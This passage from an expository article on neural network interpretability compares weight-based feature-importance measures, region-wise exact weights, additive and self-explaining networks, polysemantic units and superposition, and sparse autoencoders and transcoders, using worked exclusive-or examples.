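$$s = -\mathrm{ReLU}(T-37.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(36.5-T).$$

The connection weight of temperature is −1 + 1 = 0, although nothing else affects the score. Garson's algorithm gives temperature all the importance.

### Three networks for exclusive-or

In the exclusive-or network from the previous section, both switches have a weight of 1 into each hidden unit, so Garson's algorithm assigns each switch half of the importance. This split is reasonable, but the algorithm would give the same result for two switches whose effects simply added together. Olden's method gives each switch a score of −1, which is the correct effect of turning it on only if the other switch is already on. Averaged over the four inputs, the effect of turning on a switch is 0.

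Other networks compute exclusive-or just as well with different connection weights.

| Output of the network | Garson's share for each switch | Connection weight of each switch |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | 50% | −1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ | 50% | 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x_1-x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ | 50% | +1 |

All three networks give the right answer for all four inputs. Someone who had only the connection weights would conclude that the switches count against "yes" in the first network, have no effect in the second, and count in favour of it in the third. The connection weights therefore depend on how a network computes its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

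The sum of the products of absolute weights, $\sum_j |u_{cj}||v_{ji}|$, is an upper bound on the absolute value of the feature's local weight at any input, because the slopes of ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never exceed 1. Dividing the products into shares removes this guarantee. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) proves a bound of this kind for the influence of a hidden unit, with a definition inspired by Garson's algorithm. In the first exclusive-or network, the bound is 1 + 2 = 3, but the local weight is never larger than 1. If the bound is tiny, small changes in the feature hardly matter, but a large bound doesn't show whether they matter.

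### The 2004 comparison and its critics

For some years, the main evidence in favour of connection weights was a simulation in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004). The paper responded to a 2003 review that had compared eight methods on a real dataset. The review could not establish which method was most accurate because nobody knew the true importance of the features in that dataset. Olden and colleagues generated artificial data from numerical relationships they had chosen, then checked how closely each method's ranking of the features matched the true one.

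The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked every feature correctly. The others identified only the first few important features or none. Garson's algorithm did worst, although it was the method ecologists used most.

In 2007, *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* tested a method that doesn't use the weights. It replaces one feature's values with random ones and measures how much this harms the network's predictions. On artificial data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships, the method found the correct order of importance every time and did at least as well as connection weights. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most earlier comparisons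 shared methodological shortcomings. In Fischer's own simulation, Garson's method was preferable to connection weights in every sample, which reversed the 2004 result.

Part of the explanation may be that a simulation favours the method whose definition of importance suits its artificial data. Adding up signed products should work well if every feature pushes the output steadily in one direction, but if a feature's effect reverses, as with body temperature, the products cancel and absolute values do better. A high score in one simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work on a network trained on data whose structure is unknown.

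The same method may rank features differently each time a network is trained, because the weights vary with the starting values and the training. *Uso e estabilidade de seletores de variáveis baseados nos pesos de conexão*, a thesis on such methods, points out that most studies nevertheless apply them to a single trained network. *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights* (da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa, 2021) measured the variation in rankings with a voting procedure. The rankings from Garson's and Olden's methods were fairly stable on artificial datasets but considerably less so on real ones.

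Researchers still use both measures, partly because they are easy to run. NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistical language R, provides each as a single command. Its Garson command accepts only networks with one hidden layer and one output, while its Olden command also accepts networks with multiple hidden layers and outputs. The documentation advises against comparing Olden's values between models. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses connection weights to rank genes by their importance for blood pressure, but notes that researchers do not consider any importance measure for neural networks a gold standard. The two approaches sometimes agree, as in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, where connection weights and a modified Garson's algorithm rank the variables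 in the same order.

NeuralNetTools also includes the *Lek profile*, which plots the network's prediction as one feature varies while the others are held at several fixed levels in turn. For exclusive-or, the plot shows that turning on the first switch raises the prediction when the second is off and lowers it when the second is on. The plot takes longer to read than a single number, but it shows the interaction that both weight-based measures miss.

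### Exact weights for each region of inputs

The local weights of a ReLU network stay the same as long as the same hidden units are on. Chu and colleagues' OpenBox method uses this to describe such networks completely. For a given input, the method records which units are on. Deleting the others leaves a linear network, and multiplying its weights gives one exact weight for each pair of feature and class.

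A linear condition on the features determines whether each unit is on, so the inputs that turn on the same units form a region with flat sides, called a convex polytope. The first exclusive-or network has three such regions if its inputs can take any value.

| Region | Hidden units on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2 \le 0$ | None | 0 |
| $0 < x_1+x_2 \le 1$ | First | $x_1+x_2$ |
| $x_1+x_2 > 1$ | Both | $2-x_1-x_2$ |

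These three lines describe the whole network. Two hidden units can have four on–off combinations, but only three occur here because the second unit is never on without the first.

The method works for any number of layers. Knauth (2020), in *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, gives an example with two features, a hidden layer of three units and another of two:

$$\begin{aligned}
a_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+2x_2+2), & a_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2-1), & a_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1),\\
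b_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a_1+a_2-5a_3-2), & b_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(7a_2-4a_3+1), & s&=b_1-4b_2-5.
\end{aligned}$$

At $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, the units $a_2$ and $b_2$ are off. Deleting them leaves

$$s = 2(3x_1+2x_2+2)-5(x_1-1)-2-5 = x_1+4x_2+2,$$

which is 8 at this input, the same as the full network's score. So both features raise the score here, and the second has four times the effect of the first. The formula holds wherever the same units are on, which works out as $x_1 \ge 1.25$ with $x_2$ above $-(x_1+7)/4$ and no higher than $x_1+1$. Olden's method, applied to all the layers, gives connection weights of 44 and −23. The second has the wrong sign for every input in this region, mainly because the products include paths through the two units that are off.

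Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small networks that classified 784-pixel images of clothing. The network correctly classified 99.9% of test images of ankle boots and bags, compared with 99.7% for logistic regression. Coats and pullovers were harder to tell apart, and the accuracies fell to 86.8% and 83.9%. The researchers also compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits an approximate linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. LIME was too slow to process all the test images in 24 hours, so they used 600 from each dataset.

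OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, as its method guarantees, while LIME's approximations sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave exactly the same weights to the image and the one most similar to it, because both were in the same region. LIME's explanations of similar images differed more. Setting the pixels with the largest weights to zero also changed the network's predictions more with OpenBox's weights than with LIME's.

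### Why regions do not give a global account

Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so $N$ hidden units allow up to $2^N$ regions, but the number that occurs in practice can be far smaller. In a network with two inputs and 22 hidden units, the training data fell into 266 of about 4.2 million possible regions. The clothing networks each had ten hidden units, which allow 1,024 regions. Their training images fell into 78 regions for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers.

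Even 78 regions require 61,152 numbers, because each region has one weight per pixel for the difference between the two classes. The network itself has only 6,292 weights. Each region also needs a description of its borders, and a new image may fall into a region that contains no training images. Larger networks can have far more regions. In the worst case, every input has its own region, so the list amounts to a separate explanation for each input.

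Chu and colleagues reduced the number of regions by training networks with sparse, non-negative weights. This left 3 regions for boots and bags and 18 for coats and pullovers, with almost no loss of test accuracy. The weights also highlighted recognisable parts of the clothes, such as the collar of a coat. One region contained more than 98% of the coats and pullovers used in training, so a single set of weights described how the network classified nearly all of them.

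That set of weights classified 89.4% of the training images in its region correctly. Even if it got every other training image wrong, its overall accuracy would be about 88%, compared with 84.7% for Chu and colleagues' logistic regression. A single-layer network with better weights could therefore have closed much of the gap. Here, the hidden layers seem to have helped training find a good linear classifier more than they helped the network treat different images differently.

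Regions are easier to describe when a network has only one hidden layer. Each unit has a fixed border, and a region depends only on which side of each border an input lies. In a deeper network, a later unit's border changes direction wherever an earlier unit switches on or off. Knauth therefore "flattens" deep networks by using the linear formulas from their regions as the hidden units of a new network with one hidden layer, then fitting only the output weights. In preliminary tests, the flattened networks did not appear less accurate. Sudjianto, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Iterative Feature Embedding*, build a wide network with one hidden layer from several narrow ones trained on different parts of the data. They report that it consistently outperformed networks of the same type trained in the usual way, and beat deeper networks in many experiments. A wide layer can still have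 many regions, so they also combine the local weights to estimate each feature's overall effect.

### Additive networks

Another approach is to restrict the network before training so that its features cannot interact. In an additive network (the neural additive model again), the class score is a sum of one learned curve per feature:

$$s_c = b_c+\sum_i f_{ci}(x_i).$$

Only the shape of a curve has meaning, because adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves every score the same. Subtracting each curve's average from it removes this ambiguity, much as subtracting the mean across classes did for softmax weights.

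However, no additive network can compute exclusive-or. Together, the two "yes" cases use $f_1(0)$, $f_1(1)$, $f_2(0)$ and $f_2(1)$ once each, as do the two "no" cases, so both pairs of scores have the same total. The "yes" scores therefore cannot both be positive while the "no" scores are both zero or below.

An additive network also gives a curve to every feature, which is too much to read when there are hundreds. Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, presented a design called SparXnet at the AAAI conference that keeps only a few. The user chooses a number of pathways, $K$, and each pathway selects a feature and learns a curve for it:

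$$s=\beta+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,f_k\Big(\sum_i W_{ki}\,x_i\Big),\qquad W_{ki}=\frac{e^{w_{ki}/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{w_{kl}/\tau}}.$$

The second formula is a softmax over the features, with a temperature $\tau$ that is gradually lowered during training. If the trainable values $w$ for three features are 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives selection weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1, the first weight is 0.99995 and the pathway effectively uses one feature. Starting with a high temperature allows different features to be tested before the selection narrows to one.

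In a test with one relevant feature and two to five irrelevant ones, SparXnet found the relevant feature every time and recovered the shape of its curve. SparXnet's average squared error on test data stayed near 0.005, while an ordinary network's ranged from 0.03 to 0.42 and varied greatly between runs. This test suits SparXnet because the true rule used a single feature.

Ledent and Liu also compared six kinds of model on real data. They measured each model's performance by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

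| Dataset | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | Additive network | SparXnet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.854 | 0.887 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.924 |
| Breast cancer | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.645 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Credit risk | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.849 | 0.910 | 0.949 |
| Customer churn | 0.837 | 0.754 | 0.784 | 0.832 | 0.838 |
| Heart disease | 0.945 | 0.874 | 0.546 | 0.853 | 0.950 |
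| Recidivism | 0.716 | 0.668 | 0.669 | 0.703 | 0.715 |

(XGBoost combines many decision trees. The sixth model was a single decision tree.)

Ledent and Liu say that SparXnet is among the top three on every dataset, but it is fourth on heart disease. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layer, beats SparXnet on four of the six datasets, so on those four a user could have had plain weights and better predictions. The additive network's scores of 0.645 and 0.546 probably reflect poor training, because its curves could have been straight lines, which are all that logistic regression uses.

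SparXnet's own scores may be somewhat inflated. Ledent and Liu averaged the five runs out of thirty with the lowest validation loss, and they also tuned the random seed that split the data into training and test sets.

The scores also do not measure how readable each model was. The softmax may not select a single feature, and a pathway that mixes several features can be more accurate but harder to interpret. For credit risk, Ledent and Liu describe in detail one model that they trained with an extra temperature setting to make the selection sharper. The model identified age, length of employment and the loan's size relative to income as significant. Its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.91 in the table and 0.85 for logistic regression.

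The "guarantee" in the paper's title concerns how much training data is needed. Ledent and Liu prove that, if the curves are not too steep, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of pathways and only logarithmically with the number of available features. The theorem does not guarantee that the selected features are the right ones. Once each pathway in a SparXnet has narrowed to one feature, the network is also additive, so it cannot represent interactions either.

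### Networks that compute new weights for each input

The interpretable feedforward networks of Li and colleagues do allow interactions. Their hidden layers do not produce the class scores directly. They produce a complete table of feature-to-class weights, $W(x)$, which the network then applies to the same input:

$$s_c=b_c+\sum_i W_{ci}(x)\,x_i .$$

The last step is the same as in a single-layer network, and $W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to class $c$. For exclusive-or, the hidden layers can give the first switch a weight of 1 when the second switch is off and −1 when it is on.

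This design is about as accurate as an ordinary network. On the ten handwritten digits, Li and colleagues' interpretable network classified 98.06% of test images correctly, 0.4 percentage points below the ordinary network and more than 5 above softmax regression. On their artificial data, where classes depend on combinations of features, it reached 98.19%, 0.4 points above the ordinary network. The interpretable networks are much larger, though, because the last layer has to produce a weight for every pair of feature and class. The version for digits grew from 0.9 million to 4.8 million parameters, and a convolutional version, a type designed for images, grew from 1.2 million to 72.3 million.

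Li and colleagues also used the artificial data to check the explanations. Each example had 1,000 yes-or-no features. When $N$ features determined an example's class, they measured what share of these were among the $N$ features with the largest contributions. For correctly classified examples, the average share with ten classes was 98.55% for the interpretable network and 86.81% for softmax regression. With two classes, it was 91.39% and 83.96%. Softmax regression has simpler weights, but its explanations were worse here because it could not represent the combinations of features that determined the classes.

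The test favours the design in one respect, because every pattern consists of features that are present. A feature with a value of 0 contributes 0, whatever its weight. The black background in images of digits can therefore never count as evidence, although the lack of ink in the middle is a good reason to classify an image as the digit 0. The artificial data had a default class for examples that contained none of the patterns, and contributions from features that are present cannot show that a pattern is absent.

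A deeper problem is that the same scores can come from different tables of weights. Three ways of computing exclusive-or in this form are:

| Weight of first switch | Weight of second switch | Contributions when both are on |
|---|---|---|
| $1-2x_2$ | $1$ | −1 and +1 |
| $1$ | $1-2x_1$ | +1 and −1 |
| $1-x_2$ | $1-x_1$ | 0 and 0 |

All three give the correct score for every input, but one attributes the "no" to the first switch, one to the second, and one to neither. They fit the training data equally well, so the explanation depends on which solution training happens to find.

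The weights also do not show how changing a feature would affect the score. In the first row, the second switch always has a weight of 1, but turning it on when the first switch is on lowers the score by 1, because it also changes the first switch's weight from 1 to −1. OpenBox's weights do not have this problem within a region, because they are the rates at which the network's scores change with each feature. Two networks that compute the same scores throughout a region must therefore have the same weights there.

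## Whether hidden units have meanings

Most of the methods so far combine the weights on either side of a hidden unit, regardless of what the unit computes. Another approach is to find out what each hidden unit responds to, then read the weights from the units to the classes. Units might acquire meanings during training, even though step 5 of the argument, that hidden units have no given meaning, seems to rule out this approach. *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, a philosophy paper, likewise lists reliance on parameters "whose semantics is undefined" among the typical properties of deep networks.

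### The last layer of a digit classifier

Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, trained a network on the MNIST digits with hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU units. They then treated the weights from the last hidden layer to the ten digits as evidence for or against each digit. For five of the digits, they single out these units:

| Digit | Units that favour it | Units that count against it |
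|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 8 | 4, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 6, 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2, 3 |

The last layer is a single-layer network whose features are the hidden units, so its weights are the exact effects of those units on the scores. Units 6 and 8 favour the digit 0, but we can't learn anything about an image from that unless we know what they detect, and the weights are little help in finding out. Unit 6 also favours the digit 1, which looks very different from a 0, so it might detect something the two digits share or two unrelated things.

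Yerrapati and colleagues picture what a unit detects by averaging the training images that switch it on and subtracting the average of those that leave it off. They display pictures for units 8, 9 and 10, but never put into words what unit 6 or unit 8 detects. Such averages can mislead. If a unit responds to a loop at either the top or the bottom, the average is a blur that resembles neither. The average may also look like a whole 0 when the unit responds only to one small curve that nearly every 0 contains.

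The same paper includes an exclusive-or network whose hidden units are easy to name. One turns on when at least one switch is on, and the other only when both are, so Yerrapati and colleagues call them the OR and AND features. These names follow directly from the incoming weights because the two inputs already have names. In the digit network, units 6 and 8 each receive input from 64 other hidden units, each with 784 weights.

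### Reordering, flipping and rescaling

Hidden units may also seem meaningless because they are interchangeable. If we swap units 6 and 8 along with their biases and weights, every score stays the same. With tanh units, we can also reverse the signs of a unit's bias and of all the weights into and out of it, since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. For example, $3\tanh(2x-1)$ equals $-3\tanh(-2x+1)$. Ten tanh units have 10! = 3,628,800 orders and $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations of signs, so about 3.7 billion settings of the weights give the same function.

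These changes make a unit's position and sign arbitrary, but they do not affect what it responds to. A unit that moves keeps its incoming weights, so the same images activate it. Flipping its sign only turns high values into low ones, much as a lender could record debts as negative savings. Input features can be rearranged in the same way, although they have labels and hidden units do not. The lender could swap the columns for income and missed payments, along with their weights, without changing the network's decisions or making income meaningless.

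For tanh networks with one hidden layer, the function the network computes determines almost everything about its hidden units. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives a new proof of this result, which goes back to Héctor Sussmann in 1992. The result covers networks with no redundant units: every unit has some non-zero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two units have the same incoming weights and bias up to a change of sign. If two such networks give the same outputs throughout even one small region of inputs, they have the same hidden units apart from order and signs.

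The outputs of ReLU networks leave more freedom in what the hidden units respond to. The first and third exclusive-or networks in the previous section give the same output for all inputs from 0 to 1. The first network's units respond to switches that are on, while the third's respond to switches that are off. We can't tell from these outputs which pair of units a network has, but every unit in both networks has a clear meaning.

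In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) study networks that give the same output for every possible input. They prove that almost every ReLU architecture has a range of weight settings that the network's function determines completely, apart from reordering and rescaling the hidden units. Other settings can be changed in other ways without changing the function, even when no unit can be removed.

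Yerrapati and colleagues note that in the digit classifier, the digit 6 has some of the strongest negative weights in the last layer, particularly from units 1, 4 and 5. But as in any ReLU network, we could scale up unit 1's bias and incoming weights and scale down its outgoing weights by the same factor without changing any score. Its negative weight on the digit 6 would then look small. We can still compare a single unit's weights for different digits, but to compare weights from different units, we first need to standardise the units' outputs, as with input features.

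### Units that respond to unrelated things

Experiments give a better reason to doubt that single units have clear meanings. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, describe two units that Chris Olah and colleagues found in image classifiers. One responded to golf balls, tennis balls, footballs and baseballs, so "sports ball" describes it well. The other responded to cats and foxes, but also to cars. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*. According to Browne and Swift, units with clear meanings seem to be the exception. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a similar result for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, where units in a random sample of 50 typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

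The outgoing weights of a polysemantic unit are hard to describe in words. Suppose the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars has a weight of 2 towards the class "vehicle". Raising the unit's output by 1 still raises the vehicle score by exactly 2, but a photograph of a fox raises the score through the same weight as a photograph of a car, so we can't summarise the weight as "car parts count towards vehicle". Other units may cancel the effect for foxes, so we would have to look at several units together to see how a fox changes the score overall.

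One proposed cause of polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a direction spread over many units. For instance, three features can share two hidden units. Suppose the features are whiskers, wheels and leaves, each 1 if present and 0 if not, and the hidden units have no activation function.

| Feature present | Output of unit 1 | Output of unit 2 |
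|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Leaves | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three rows point 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows on a plane. The next layer detects a feature by using that feature's row as its weights and applying a ReLU. For an image with only wheels, the total for wheels is (−0.5)² + 0.87² ≈ 1, and the totals for whiskers and leaves are both about −0.5. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the layer correctly detects only wheels. Unit 1 by itself can't distinguish wheels from leaves, since it outputs −0.5 for both.

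Features stored this way interfere with each other when they occur together. If whiskers and wheels are both present, the network detects each at half strength. If all three features are present, their contributions cancel and both units output 0, as they would for an empty image. This storage therefore works best when features rarely appear together.

Polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. If one unit computes wheels plus leaves and another computes wheels minus leaves, both respond to both features, even though there are as many units as features. Averaging the two outputs recovers wheels. In both examples the meanings belong to combinations of units, so someone who examined one unit at a time would miss them. Sparse autoencoders are a method of searching for such combinations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the directions found by a sparse autoencoder were considerably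 easier to interpret than single units.

### Single units and random directions

If meanings belong to directions, single units may be no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using a digit classifier and AlexNet, a photograph classifier. They searched images not used in training for those that activated a given unit most strongly. They then did the same for a random direction, by giving every unit in the layer a random weight and finding the images with the largest weighted sum of activations.

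Single units and random directions both produced groups of images that looked alike. Among the digits, one unit's images had a diagonal straight stroke, and one random direction's images had a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

They judged the groups by eye and looked only at the images with the strongest responses. They acknowledge that this analysis does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs. The test may also be too easy to pass. Images with similar hidden values often look similar, so the most extreme images in almost any direction are likely to have something in common. A coherent group of images is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a meaning, and the same is true for a random direction.

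The activation function gives a mathematical reason to expect single units to differ somewhat from mixtures of units. In a hidden layer with no activation function, we could replace the units with rotated mixtures of themselves and adjust the next layer so that the network computes the same thing. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the same rotation would usually change what the network computes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that the hidden values in trained networks tend to cluster around the directions that the activation function singles out. When the researchers used activation functions that singled out other directions, the values clustered around those instead.

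De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared how well single units and random mixtures of units match across 12 language models. They gave the models the same 627 sentences and matched each unit in one model with the unit in another that responded most similarly. They then measured the correlation between matched units on sentences they had not used for matching. For comparison, they repeated the process after a random rotation, which turns every unit into a mixture of all the units but preserves the distances between sentences.

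The average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a full random rotation, and the original units scored higher in all 12 pairs of models. Single units also matched brain scans of people reading the sentences better than random mixtures did, with correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. In nearly every comparison, the best rotation the researchers could find did better than the original units. The differences between single units and random mixtures are small enough that they would be hard to see in rows of example images, so the result is compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues observed.

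De Varda and colleagues also argue that a polysemantic unit need not be meaningless. It may respond to several things and still favour some kinds of information more than a random mixture would.

### Browne and Swift's argument

Browne and Swift argue that nobody can explain a deep network without knowing what its hidden units mean. They begin with *counterfactual explanations*, which give the smallest change to an input that would have altered the decision. A bank might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have granted the loan if they had earned £45,000. Researchers use the same calculation to produce adversarial examples, such as images that a network confidently misclassifies after changes too faint for people to notice. The calculation seems to explain the loan decision, but it makes the image classifier more puzzling.

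Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, had suggested two reasons for the difference. One was that adversarial examples change too many inputs at once, and the other was that the altered images do not belong to any possible world. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a network, and that this explains nothing either. They also point out that altered images still fool networks after someone prints and photographs them. They conclude that the difference lies in what the inputs mean, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

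1. An explanation must use terms that its audience understands.
2. "Income" is such a term, but the redness of one pixel is not.
3. Deep networks usually work on raw data such as pixels, and researchers have not reliably found meanings for the hidden units.
4. A calculation cannot supply meanings that its terms lack.
5. So no calculation on the pixels or hidden units can explain a decision, unless someone discovers what the units mean.

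Browne and Swift imagine an explanation that a network labelled an image "building" because hidden unit 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had a value of 0.32, and that it would have labelled the image "car" if the value had been 0.87. This explanation has the same form as the one about income, and it would be just as useful if the description of the unit were accurate.

The claim about pixels is too strong for some networks. In a single-layer classifier for MNIST 3s and 7s, the weight image can show both digits, because the digits are centred and similar in size, so each pixel has a similar role in every image. In ordinary photographs, a car can be anywhere, so no fixed set of pixels corresponds to a hubcap.

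The fourth premise is true of methods that take their terms as given, such as a search for the smallest change in the pixels. But a calculation can also find the images that activate a unit most strongly, and a person may then recognise what those images have in common. Browne and Swift discuss such methods and regard the search for meanings as unfinished. By their own standard, a unit means "whiskers" to the extent that it reliably correlates with whiskers, so meaning is a matter of degree. The argument therefore shows what an explanation of a deep network needs, but not that one is impossible.

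### Whether labels solve the problem

The argument also assumes that names such as "income" settle what the inputs mean. John Wentworth (2022) questions this assumption in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, using a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The calculations don't use these labels, so the same model could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how both affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If we replaced the labels with random strings, the diagram would look much less interpretable.

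Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. A label does not establish that connection, so someone checking whether a node called "tree" tracks trees faces the same problem as someone studying an unlabelled hidden unit.

A commenter on the post agrees with its main point but objects that the title doesn't account for size. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a problem and a neural network needs 5,000, the commenter argues, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people will understand neither. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, makes a related point about programs with hand-written facts. A rule that tyres are usually black would need exceptions for other kinds of tyre and for muddy ones, and a program that covered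 the whole world this way would be too long and complicated to understand. The two kinds of digit classifier also differ in their number of unlabelled units, with none in a single-layer network and 80 in the network that Yerrapati and colleagues trained.

Wentworth's argument also applies to the loan network. The network multiplies the number in one column by 0.8, whatever the column's heading. Suppose the lender's software enters 0 whenever an applicant leaves the income box blank. The weight still gives the exact effect of the number, but the network treats applicants who skipped the question as if they earned nothing. "Income counts towards approval" is then a misleading description of a correct weight. Even in a single-layer network, the accuracy of a reading of the weights depends on how accurately the features are named.

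Input names can be wrong, but they usually come from a known method of measurement and are much easier to check than names for hidden units. The lender can compare the income column with payslips and application forms without knowing anything about the network. A hidden unit has no such records, so a name for what it responds to is a hypothesis that still has to be tested by studying the network itself.

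### Hidden units as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose a way to describe units that does not require each to have a single meaning. They treat a hidden unit as a reason for or against statements such as "this image shows a 3". They run the network on a sample of images and record the unit's output $r$ for each. If all the images start out equally probable, the strength of the reason for a statement $A$ works out as

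$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ over images where } A \text{ is true}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ over images where } A \text{ is false}} .$$

The strength is positive if the unit's output tends to be higher when the statement is true. For example, a unit might be tested on ten images, one of each digit, and output 2 for the 3 and the 8 and 0 for the rest. Its strength would then be 0.73 for "this is a 3", 0.73 for "this is an 8" and −0.44 for each of the other digits. A polysemantic unit can therefore be described by its strengths for all the statements instead of by one name.

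Hornischer and Leitgeb applied this to LeNet, an early type of image classifier, using 1,024 test images of digits. Units in the early layers had fairly low strengths for or against the digit 3, while units in later layers had higher ones. To test whether the strengths reflected how the network works, they changed the outputs of units in a late hidden layer. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 units that counted most strongly against that digit and replaced each unit's output with its average output minus three times its current output. For every digit except 1, this always changed the network's answer.

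Large changes to almost any 20 units might have had a similar effect, so a harder test is better evidence. The researchers changed the 20 units that most favoured a particular digit to try to make the network classify images of other digits as that digit. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

They also tested a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. When they altered the five units that most favoured "positive" and set the five that counted most against it to their averages, the answer changed for 97.9% of the reviews that the model had correctly classified as positive. The corresponding change in the other direction switched the answer for 98.6% of the reviews correctly classified as negative.

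The strengths depend on the arbitrary scale of ReLU units. If we double the output of the unit for 3s and 8s and halve its outgoing weights, the network's scores stay the same, but the unit's strength for "this is a 3" rises from 0.73 to 1.03. Comparing the strengths of different units therefore has the same problem as comparing their outgoing weights.

The method can also test only the statements someone chooses. If the statements are all about which digit an image shows, the results link hidden units to classes, which the output weights already do in part. To learn what unit 6 detects, we would need statements about the image itself, such as "there is a closed loop", and a sample of images labelled for each statement. The method could then measure how strongly unit 6 supports each statement, but a person would still have to think of the right ones.

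## Recovering features first and then reading the weights between them

A weight between two hidden units becomes informative once someone knows what both units respond to. Chris Olah, Chelsea Voss and colleagues read an image classifier this way in a series of essays in 2020 and 2021. They named units by looking at the images that activated them, then inspected the weights between the named units. A car unit, for example, had positive weights from a window unit in the upper part of its view and from a wheel unit in the lower part, matching the layout of a car. In the next layer, however, the network spread its information about cars over several units that mainly responded to dogs, so a weight into one of those units has no simple description.

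To try to avoid the problem of these polysemantic units, some researchers search a trained network for combinations of units with clearer meanings and calculate the weights between those combinations. Others change the network's design before training so that its own weights are easier to read.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers in this field call a meaningful direction in a hidden layer a "feature". The name *hidden feature* keeps such directions apart from input features such as income. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds hidden features by learning to copy a layer's values. If $h$ is the list of those values for one input, the autoencoder computes

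$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh+e),\qquad \hat h=Dz+d,$$

and training adjusts $E$, $e$, $D$ and $d$ to minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises activity, so most of the numbers in $z$ are 0 for any given input. Each $z_i$ is the activity of one hidden feature. Row $i$ of $E$ is its *input direction*, which determines when it is active, and column $i$ of $D$ is its *output direction*, which it adds to the copy. There are usually many more hidden features than units, so whiskers, wheels and leaves can each have their own number even if they share two units. The autoencoder does not name the features, so someone still has to look at the inputs that activate each one and work out what those inputs have in common.

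A *transcoder* uses the same formulas with a different target. It takes a hidden layer's inputs and learns to predict the layer's outputs. The trained transcoder is a wider substitute for the layer, with only a few units active at a time.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this difference matters for reading weights. Suppose one autoencoder has found hidden features before an ordinary hidden layer and another has found some after it. Any influence between the two sets passes through the layer's own units, whose slopes depend on the input, so the analyst gets only a local weight. A transcoder replaces those units. Dunefsky and colleagues worked with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers read. If hidden feature $i$ has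 output direction $d_i$ and a later hidden feature $j$ has input direction $e_j$, then $i$ contributes

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

to the total that determines whether $j$ is active. The factor $z_i$ changes with the input. The product $d_i\cdot e_j$, which multiplies the two directions entry by entry and adds the results, does not. It is a fixed weight from one hidden feature to another, usually called a *virtual weight*.

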